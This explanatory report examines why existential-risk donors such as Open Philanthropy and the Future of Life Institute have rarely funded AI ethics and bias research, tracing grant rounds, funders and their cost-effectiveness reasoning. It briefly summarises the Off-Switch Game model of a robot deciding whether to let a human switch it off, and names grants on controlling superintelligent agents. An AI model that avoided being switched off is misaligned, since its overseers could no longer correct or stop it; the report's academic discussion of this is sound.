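# Why existential-risk philanthropy has rarely funded AI ethics and present-harms research

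## What are existential-risk philanthropy and AI ethics research?

Existential-risk philanthropy is private giving that aims to lower the chance of human extinction, or of another disaster from which humanity would never recover. Its donors worry about engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics research examines fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, and it centres on harms to identifiable people. Both are concerned with what can go wrong with AI, but existential-risk donors have rarely funded AI ethics research. Two papers, one from each side, illustrate how different the work and its funding can be.

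*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. It tested them on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and by skin type on a scale dermatologists use. Overall, the products were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, but their error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Police forces use related software that, unlike these products, identifies people, and Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a confident false match could lead to a wrongful accusation.

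In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot has only an estimate of how much the human would value the action. Suppose it puts a 60% chance on the action being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance on −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a human who knows what she wants will allow the good action and block the bad one. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide. Waiting has no advantage if the robot is already certain, and it is worse than acting at once if the human errs too often. If she decides by coin toss, for example, waiting is worth only 1. The paper's example of a human who errs too often is an unaccompanied toddler in a self-driving car. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues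 also found that a robot becomes less useful if it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Future of Life Institute, both prominent donors on AI catastrophe, along with the US National Science Foundation and two centres at Berkeley. Buolamwini and Gebru named no funder for their audit, but other foundations have funded the organisations each went on to build. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research, art and advocacy. Its donors include the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Ford Foundation, which gave it core support in 2019 and approved a further $1.33 million in August 2023. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) has flexible support from the MacArthur Foundation.

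### The two fields

AI safety research, which includes the paper *The Off-Switch Game*, is about keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and under human control. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People disagree about whose intentions should count when developers, users and the wider public want different things.

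AI ethics and AI safety researchers have different ideas of failure. By the standard of *Gender Shades*, a classifier that is right nine times in ten has failed if most of its mistakes fall on one group of people. A safety researcher may consider a system a failure even if it works extremely well for everyone, because its operators could not stop it if they needed to. Ethics researchers therefore tend to start from present harms, the damage that deployed systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest or intrusive surveillance. Safety researchers more often start from a capability that a system has or may soon have and consider what could follow. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers from the two fields and found the same contrast, but also considerable overlap, particularly on transparency, reproducibility and weak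 governance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their collection of ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences that began in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where *Gender Shades* appeared in the first year, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and their workshops, in preprints, on laboratory websites and on forums such as LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore assembled their safety collection from an earlier survey and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individual authors. They left out blog posts, where much of the field's newest thinking appears.

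"Existential-risk philanthropy" and "AI ethics research" are rough labels. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff, 2024), the fullest history of the donors, warns that such broad descriptions "inevitably oversimplify and mischaracterize" many of the people involved. Members of both communities work on privacy, manipulation, job losses and independent auditing. Many researchers fit either label, including Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who publishes in both areas. How often the two groups write together is a separate question that can be measured.

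### Where the fields came from

AI ethics grew out of older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots. Campos and Schiff attribute its growth up to 2020 to worries about autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias. It drew in philosophers, sociologists, economists and historians as well as computer scientists. It also gained official attention unusually fast for a new field, and government strategies on AI now routinely include long passages on ethics.

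AI safety research began much further from public life than AI ethics research did. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first wanted to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, but in 2005 the institute turned to the danger such a system might pose. At Oxford the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024 after 19 years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to the argument that such AI could be dangerous. Many of the early participants were transhumanists, people who welcome the prospect of a "post-human" future, and a few private donors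 kept the work going.

Effective altruism then gave this small circle a much larger philanthropic base. The movement, which a group of Oxford academics named in 2011, tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Some of its members, though not all, accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. If people not yet born count as much as people alive now, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a slight cut in the risk of extinction may outweigh a large benefit to the present generation. Donors can worry about AI catastrophe without accepting longtermism, because those who expect the danger within a few decades can fear for people already alive.

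Donors committed large sums to AI risk in 2015 and 2016. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky set up a programme on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff write that power then shifted from MIRI to effective altruists who thought the technical problem less hopeless and wanted to work on it with industry. This closeness to industry has been contentious within the movement too. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI argued that it had sped up the technology they feared. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the donors moved much of their effort into policy.

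Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that these donors and researchers formed close ties with AI companies but largely failed to form them with AI ethics researchers, who were arguably the more natural allies. They attribute the rift to cultural and ideological differences and to a disagreement over which problems matter most. Some people on the ethics side thought the fear of catastrophe was exaggerated and distracted from bias and privacy, while some on the safety side thought catastrophe mattered far more than those concerns. Resentment over public attention and funding then made the disagreement worse.

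Open Philanthropy's staff chose "transformative AI" as their programme's target. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added that most people who encountered the phrase underestimated how large a change it meant. By his measures of human well-being and empowerment, the industrial revolution changed the world more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. He also cited the organisation's earlier estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI on this scale would arrive by 2036. Under this definition, work on a biased face classifier, though it addresses a real problem, belongs in the programme only if it also helps with the larger transition.

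### Who the funders are

In this report, a catastrophic-risk funder is a donor or grantmaker who chooses AI grants mainly to reduce the chance of a global disaster. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana (GiveWell, 2017). Most of its money still comes from the couple, although when it announced its change of name in November 2025, it reported more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research, so the term "catastrophic-risk funder" describes only part of the organisation.

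The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, started with funding from Musk's gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from individual supporters of effective altruism and made more than 820 mostly small grants from 2017 onwards. Its managers stepped back in August 2026, and EA Funds, which housed it, replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund with new staff. Other funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs funds independently of Coefficient Giving.

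AI ethics has an older and more varied set of funders. The Ford Foundation's money came from the car-making family, the MacArthur Foundation's from an insurance magnate, and Omidyar Network's from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from search engines. All four have funded Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of AI. So has the taxpayer-funded US National Science Foundation, which also supported *The Off-Switch Game*. Companies fund AI ethics too, sometimes including scrutiny of their own industry. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she helped to audit Microsoft's classifier, and Data & Society has received money from a technology-ethics laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame.

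### What "exclusion" could mean

The claim that catastrophic-risk funders exclude AI ethics can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The simplest is that funders have a written rule against it. The scope of EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund comes close to such a rule. It covers technical safety, governance and supporting work such as forecasting, plus a small minority of grants on subjects such as the possible sentience of digital minds. An audit of hiring software does not obviously fit that scope, though nothing in the text forbids one. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the "vast majority" of the AI work the organization funds still aims at mitigating catastrophic risk, which is a priority and not a prohibition.

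An eligible proposal can still lose on the scoring. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for every applicant, Tallinn estimates how far to defer to each evaluator, and software turns these estimates into grants. The fund has run a Fairness Track since at least 2024, and its evaluators in 2025 were Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár and the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists their recommendation of $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. The evaluators on the other two tracks were free to consider the same application but recommended nothing for it. This is only one case, and some of them may not have looked at the application closely, but it suggests that funding can depend heavily on who the evaluators are.

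The track also covers more than AI ethics. Its largest recommendation, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the organisations from which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had collected safety papers. For the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund described the track's purpose as supporting the use of AI "to empower the disempowered", which is broader than research on bias.

Perhaps few ethics researchers also apply for funding. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff complain that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. They were writing about safety projects, so this is not direct evidence about ethics, but it means that a gap in a portfolio need not reflect a funder's decision. The Fairness Track's evaluators recommended $1.8 million in 2025, less than the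 $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. A small pool of applicants could explain the shortfall, but so could strict evaluators.

Finally, researchers may decline a grant or never apply for one because they think the donor's priorities are harmful or fear losing their independence. Readers of a public grants database cannot tell these researchers from those who applied and were rejected, because neither group appears in it.

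## Did early existential-risk grants pay for law, ethics and fairness work?

Early existential-risk grants paid for research on law and ethics, but no project in the two best-documented rounds, both from the Future of Life Institute, set out to study algorithmic discrimination. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's future, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

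### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) opened funding to any project that would make AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and not simply more capable. Its suggested topics in law and ethics included who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, whether governments should ban some autonomous weapons, how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and how far the law can protect privacy as AI gets better at interpreting camera footage, emails and shopping habits. Under economics, it suggested work on forecasting the labour market and on how a society with few jobs could flourish. The list did not include discrimination, though the institute called it "very incomplete". The institute expected to spend roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics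 and economics, and 15% on education.

Still, the institute gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. Work on a near-term problem could also get priority, but only if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards solving a long-term one.

Nearly 300 applicants competed, and outside experts reviewed their proposals in two stages. The applicants asked for $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). In July 2015 the institute announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in funding from Musk and Open Philanthropy (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Its published totals for the round range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The shares below use $6.7 million, the sum of the individual amounts in the annual report.

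Several of the winners worked on conventional questions of law and ethics. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study liability for harm caused by autonomous systems. Such liability is hard to assign because a system's makers may not have been able to predict what it would do, and the system itself is not a legal person. Asaro planned a book in which he would clarify ideas such as intention and responsibility and then recommend policy.

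Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to define "meaningful human control" of weapons. Governments had adopted the phrase in international talks without agreeing on what it meant. Roff planned a public database of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, and the organisation Article 36 was to take the results to diplomats. She described the relationship between AI and weapons as "a pressing issue now", so the institute was willing to fund work on technology already in use.

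Michael Wooldridge at Oxford received $125,000 to start developing a code of ethics for AI research, drawing on the experience of medicine. His team chose to focus on medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading. It also planned to ask whether such a code could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence. Part of the money evidently supported the philosopher Paula Boddington, whose AIES biography describes her institute-funded work on AI codes of ethics in Oxford's computer science department.

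Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, which studies bioethics. He argued that researchers in different disciplines were trying to make autonomous machines safe and controllable but often knew nothing of each other's work. The workshops were to produce a joint plan, a special report and two public symposia. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Council (2018), Wallach said the project grew out of the Puerto Rico meeting, where he had been one of the few participants from outside the AI community. He remembered the institute's ethical concerns as "particularly the existential risk question and the future of work".

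Two smaller grants dealt with the future of work. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington, where he hoped to put AI and jobs on the national agenda. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study how taxes and subsidies should change during a transition to a fully automated economy to leave society best off. Automation may leave more people dependent on redistribution, but the taxes that fund it discourage the effort that further progress depends on.

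Other winners worked on machine ethics, the attempt to make an AI system itself behave morally. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University received $200,000 to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements. His team thought existing systems looked only at the consequences of an action, whereas people also consider rights, promises, family roles and motives. The team planned to identify morally relevant features through moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning, then use game theory and voting theory to decide how a system should weigh them when they conflict.

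Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova received $275,000 for work on groups in which people and machines decide together, for example in health care. She proposed to write ethical principles as constraints with different priorities, and to limit the risk that a system would break them when unsure of the facts. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $200,000 to help planning software tell harmful side effects from harmless ones.

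Machine ethics, the subject of Conitzer and Rossi's work, concerns how a machine should choose. AI ethics research includes work such as Buolamwini and Gebru's, which examined how commercial products affected the people they misclassified. A company could use Rossi's constraints to make a system fairer, but someone would first have to decide that the principles should include fairness between groups.

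### How the 2015 money divided

The 37 projects can be sorted into five groups by the planned output described in their summaries. The law, ethics and economics group covers analysis or guidance for lawmakers, professions or economic institutions. The machine ethics group covers work to make AI systems apply moral principles or concepts. The technical group covers other methods and theory for making AI reliable, controllable or responsive to what people want. The strategy group covers forecasts, priorities and policy for very advanced AI, and the training group covers courses for students.

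| Group | Lead researchers | Projects | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Aiken, Christiano, Dietterich, Ermon, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Platzer, Rubinstein, Russell, Steunebrink, Veloso, Ziebart | 18 | $3,061,883 | 46% |
| Strategy | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% |
| Law, ethics and economics | Asaro, Roff, Vardi, Wallach, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge | 7 | $904,210 | 13% |
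| Machine ethics | Conitzer, Rossi, Sotala, Weld, Weller | 5 | $745,000 | 11% |
| Training | Salamon, Steinhardt | 2 | $199,807 | 3% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to simulate how trading software could destabilise financial markets. His project counts as economics because he meant to use the results to design market rules and regulation, but it also involved a lot of computer science. Without his grant, the group's share would be 10.5%. Adrian Weller's $50,000 study of AI agents that police other agents could equally count as technical. Stuart Russell's $342,727 project belongs with the technical work, despite having "moral" in its title, because he was looking for ways to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

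On this count, the institute spent about as much on law, ethics and economics as it had planned. Including machine ethics, as the institute's own list of topics did, raises the share to 25%. But Nick Bostrom received a single grant of $1.5 million, more than all seven law, ethics and economics projects combined, for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. The centre was to concentrate on the long-term effects of AI and on systems that exceed human abilities.

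None of the 37 summaries includes a plan to study discrimination by an algorithm. The word "bias" refers only to errors in human thinking. Anna Salamon, for example, wanted to train AI students to overcome their cognitive biases, and Conitzer hoped his system would help people notice partiality in their own moral judgements. Privacy received only slightly more attention. The institute had suggested it as a topic, but it appears mainly as a technical requirement in David Parkes's project on coordinating many AI systems.

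Some of the technical work could have helped with fairness indirectly. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to predict when an image-recognition network would be wrong, and Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago received $134,247 to stop systems being overconfident about unfamiliar data. Methods like these might flag unreliable results from a face classifier trained mostly on lighter-skinned men. But neither researcher proposed comparing errors between groups of people, as Buolamwini and Gebru later did.

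It is harder to establish why no fairness project won funding. Open Philanthropy's staff saw the applications but explained in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that they could not share the rejected ones. Reviewers may have turned down fairness proposals, or they may have received none. The field was also small in 2015, before the FAccT and AIES conferences existed. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible, and a fairness researcher reading the suggested topics could reasonably have been unsure too.

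### Open Philanthropy's change of emphasis

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because Musk had limited his share of the round to $6 million and its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. They also wanted academics to come away from this first formal competition in AI safety willing to enter the field. In the GiveWell write-up, they welcomed the variety of winning projects, including work on economic effects and autonomous weapons. They thought it was too early to know which research would matter once AI became dangerous. The directions they found most promising, though with low confidence, were transparency, robustness in unfamiliar settings, well-calibrated uncertainty, forecasting and early attempts to have AI learn human values.

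Open Philanthropy's staff were less enthusiastic about the policy work when they reviewed the round in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). They thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. By contrast, they thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have wanted to fund six policy and strategy projects directly, and suspected that at least some of these would have gone ahead without the competition. They had not evaluated any of the projects in depth and had little confidence in their judgements.

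The staff left the six unnamed to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so it is unclear whether the verdict applied to Asaro, Roff or any other particular researcher. It probably applied mostly to the law, ethics and economics group. Three of the five strategy grants went to people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism and MIRI, and the staff discussed grants to the effective altruism community separately, so only two strategy projects could have been among the six.

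It is also unclear how much law and ethics work Open Philanthropy's own money made possible. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it contributed, and the staff did not name those either. They did describe one way they had influenced the selection. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for eleven proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

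According to the review, the staff had also become "somewhat more concerned" that applicants would describe a project as AI safety and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* had already told applicants that the institute would not fund an existing research programme recast to fit the theme, which it called "fishing for money".

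Open Philanthropy's staff worried that researchers would relabel existing projects as safety work, which a computer scientist could do as easily as an ethics researcher. They did not direct this worry at ethics researchers, but they contrasted relabelled work with attempts to solve "open problems in AI control or reliability", and questions in liability law and labour economics are not obviously problems of that kind. A scholar who had already spent years on either subject would have found it harder than a newcomer to show that a proposal was new safety work.

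### The narrower round of 2018

The Future of Life Institute announced its second grants competition in December 2017. In *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), it wrote that many new institutions and funders had entered the field since 2015, but that many of them concentrated on "immediate or relatively short-term issues". Few resources, it said, went to the problems that would become crucial if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute limited the new round to AGI because it considered this work neglected.

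In 2015, applicants got priority if their work was relevant to very advanced AI, but in 2018 they had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe and beneficial. Asaro could propose to study liability for self-driving cars and shopping assistants under the 2015 terms because the subject mattered in itself, whereas in 2018 he would have had to show that safe AGI depended on it.

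The institute also reduced the share it planned to spend on non-technical fields, from about half in 2015 to about 30%. That share had to cover economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach. The other 70% would go to computer science and closely related fields.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the institute's ten grants and their amounts, which total $2 million. By the rule used for the first round, seven were technical and received 65% of the money. For instance, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 to extend a mathematical theory of general intelligence to the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. Owain Evans at Oxford received $225,000 to test whether people could break complex reasoning into many small tasks, a possible way for humans to oversee systems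 more capable than themselves.

One grant, worth 10% of the money, was for machine ethics. Peter Stone of the University of Texas planned to train software agents by having human teammates give negative feedback whenever an agent did something they considered morally bad.

The last two grants, worth 25% of the total, were for strategy. Allan Dafoe at Yale received $276,000 to study AI policy in China, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways to verify international agreements. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model a race between AI developers and find out which rewards and penalties would make them keep a safety agreement.

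No grant fell into the law, ethics and economics group, which had received 13% in 2015. Strategy's share barely changed, at 25% compared with 27%, so the institute was still interested in non-technical research but had stopped funding work on the law, ethics and economics of systems short of AGI. Ten grants are a small sample, and the institute may not have received good proposals in those fields. But the outcome closely fits the new terms, and in Conn's announcement Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, described the round as "more narrowly focused" than the first.

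The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* again listed no grants on discrimination. One grant had the word "fair" in its title, the $150,000 that Josh Tenenbaum of MIT received for "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation", but his abstract describes how teammates with different skills and knowledge coordinate without central planning. He hoped to build machines that could work with people in the same way.

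### A civil-liberties group and an ethics conference

Existential-risk donors also made grants to organisations concerned with present harms. In November 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $199,000 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, to support preliminary work by a team under Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, on policy questions raised by progress in AI. The grant's full title includes the phrase "social impacts", but Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016) lists it under the programme on risks from advanced AI.

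Open Philanthropy's staff had already talked to Eckersley at least twice. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) covers government surveillance and the risks of foreseeable uses of AI, as well as more speculative matters. A year later, the staff wanted to know how to support policy work on long-term outcomes. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), the participants discussed how to stop spies from stealing a powerful AI program, what an international agreement on AI might contain and whether anyone could prevent an arms race. The 2016 notes contain nothing on discrimination. The recipient was a civil-liberties group, but Open Philanthropy seems to have been interested mainly in advanced AI.

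The clearest link between existential-risk money and fairness research is the AIES conference. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors for the first meeting. Two were existential-risk organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. The others were DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists both existential-risk organisations again, among ten sponsors that included Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation.

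These meetings regularly covered fairness. On the first morning of talks in 2018, a session on aligning AI with human values was followed immediately by one on bias and fairness, with papers on detecting bias in text classifiers and in opaque models. That afternoon Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke about civil rights. In 2019 the first full session was on algorithmic fairness. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini won the prize for best student paper with a study of what happened after auditors publicly named biased commercial products. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on *The Off-Switch Game*, presented papers on alignment at the same conference.

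The institute's grantees also helped run the conference. Conitzer and Rossi sat on its five-member steering committee in both years, and Krakovna, Russell and Wallach were among the reviewers in 2018. Applications for the institute's AGI round closed on 25 February 2018, three weeks after the first AIES meeting ended. So the institute was helping to pay for a conference with a session on bias while refusing research grants to anyone who could not connect their work to AGI.

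Sponsorship is still a much weaker form of support than a research grant. The organisers published no amounts and did not say which sponsor paid for the students' travel or room hire. A sponsor supports an event as a whole, so Raji and Buolamwini's prize is not evidence that existential-risk money paid for their research.

The institute's decision in 2018 to make AGI a condition of its grants explains only part of what is missing from them. Liability, autonomous weapons, research ethics and jobs were in scope from the start, and the institute funded work on all four before that change. Fairness, however, had never been on its list of suggested topics or among the winning projects. The institute has taken up some present harms more recently, but in these years its only support for fairness research was a share of the cost of a conference.

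## What reasons do the funders give?

The main reason catastrophic-risk funders give is cost-effectiveness. They think a dollar spent on preventing an AI disaster is likely to do more good than a dollar spent on other problems with AI. They seldom discuss fairness research by name, and most of their reasons are general rules for choosing between problems. Individual staff members wrote many of the documents that give these reasons. When Open Philanthropy published a guide to its staff's writings on AI in 2024, it warned that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its staff often disagreed.

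### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Luke Muehlhauser, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, told a reporter in 2019 that the organisation based all its decisions on three criteria. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, tractable if extra effort would make progress on it, and neglected if it receives few resources. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019), the staff judged AI risk to be very important and mostly neglected by other funders, but were much less sure that they could make a difference. They still funded work on it because they practise "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed on a very large scale.

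80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has funded, turned the criteria into a formula in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase in a small field than in a big one. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending produces about the same amount of progress.

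Two equally important and tractable problems might receive $20 million and $200 million. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates for AI safety and AI ethics.) Doubling the spending on either would produce the same progress, but would cost another $20 million in the smaller field and $200 million in the larger one. The next dollar therefore achieves ten times as much in the smaller field. If progress is k × ln(r) when spending is r, an extra dollar adds k/r.

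A tenfold difference is not decisive by the charity's standards. The charity scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and it considers two problems close if their scores differ by three points or less. The smaller field in the illustration leads by only two points. A funder would need a gap of at least four points, a factor of 100, to be reasonably confident, so at least two more points would have to come from importance or tractability.

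The result also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem seem more or less pressing by redefining it. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, its current career guide, recommends the same three questions for comparing projects within one area, such as research into malaria and research into HIV. So even if AI ethics as a whole were well funded, a particular project within it could still be neglected.

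Suppose the $200 million field spends $2 million, or 1% of its money, on auditing one kind of software, and that these audits are as tractable as the field's other work. If the audits account for 1% of the field's importance, an extra dollar does as much good there as elsewhere in the field. If they account for 5%, it does five times as much. A funder who knows only the field's total spending cannot tell which is true.

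Even then, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, neglect is a good sign only if other people have ignored the problem for bad reasons. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the criterion leaves out how steeply returns diminish and fails for causes in which work achieves little until the last piece is in place. A campaign for a new law may be like that, since most of the benefit comes only if the law passes. The essay also argues that even a brief look at a cause is better evidence than its neglectedness. If so, neglectedness can help a funder decide which fields to examine first, but it is a weak reason to turn down a particular proposal.

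### Which risks Open Philanthropy considered most important

When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applied the three criteria to several kinds of risk. He was most concerned about misuse, such as a dictator or terrorist using AI to develop a powerful technology, and about accidents in which a highly capable system pursued the wrong goal. He gave lower priority to harms from widespread use of AI, and his main example was automation that increased inequality and left many people with worse jobs.

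Karnofsky gave these harms lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, which would give society time to respond. He also thought they were less likely to reach the scale of a global catastrophe, and he considered them somewhat less neglected. He called the ranking tentative and wrote that it "could easily change". He was also interested in the effects of AI on surveillance and policing, but he thought transformative AI accounted for most of the subject's importance. He believed the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did significant good.

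All three reasons could also apply to biased software. The argument about gradual harm is the least convincing, because society can respond to a gradual harm only if someone notices it. It took Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, for example, to reveal how often face classifiers failed on darker-skinned women. The argument about scale is much stronger, because someone can think discrimination is important and still believe that human extinction would be worse.

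### The test for policy grants

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser set out a test for grants on AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that shape the effects of AI. Work qualifies if it may improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophe, whether or not the people doing it are interested in transformative AI. Muehlhauser expected much of the funded work to concern "more immediate, tractable issues", as long as it also had a decent chance of improving the outcome from transformative AI.

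The AI need not be very advanced either. Muehlhauser gave the example of a few narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended war. In theory, the damage could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

So even an audit of a face classifier could qualify. Applicants might have argued that regulators who learn to test today's products will be better prepared to test dangerous ones. But outsiders would have found it hard to know which arguments would succeed. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of the intermediate goals it favoured, because its staff were still changing their minds about what each goal would lead to. He listed 37 grants that the organisation had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance. Many went to security think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American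 Security. The list includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation but not Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* (2025) excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI, whereas in 2020 a decent chance of helping had been enough. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its *Request for Proposals* kept the exclusion until the call closed on 25 January 2026. The exclusion applied only to this call, but the 2020 essay contained no written rule of this kind.

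Even so, the eligible topics overlapped with those of AI ethics. Coefficient Giving invited proposals on legal liability, independent audits of AI companies and incident reporting, and it gave a database of AI incidents as an example of a project it might fund. It excluded proposals based on the size of the harm they addressed, whatever their method. A lawyer could apply to study who should pay when an AI system contributes to a disaster, but would have struggled to win a grant for the same analysis of discriminatory lending software.

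Coefficient Giving has since moved staff time from this open call to looking for important gaps itself. It expects to give more to AI governance in 2026 but has not decided when to invite applications again. Ethics researchers unknown to the staff could therefore have fewer chances to present their case.

### Grants that might do harm

A policy grant may achieve nothing, or it may achieve its goal and make the world worse. Muehlhauser called doubt about whether a goal is good or bad "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for instance, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He had similar doubts about speeding up AI, which might make politics more cooperative through faster economic growth but would leave researchers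 less time to develop safeguards.

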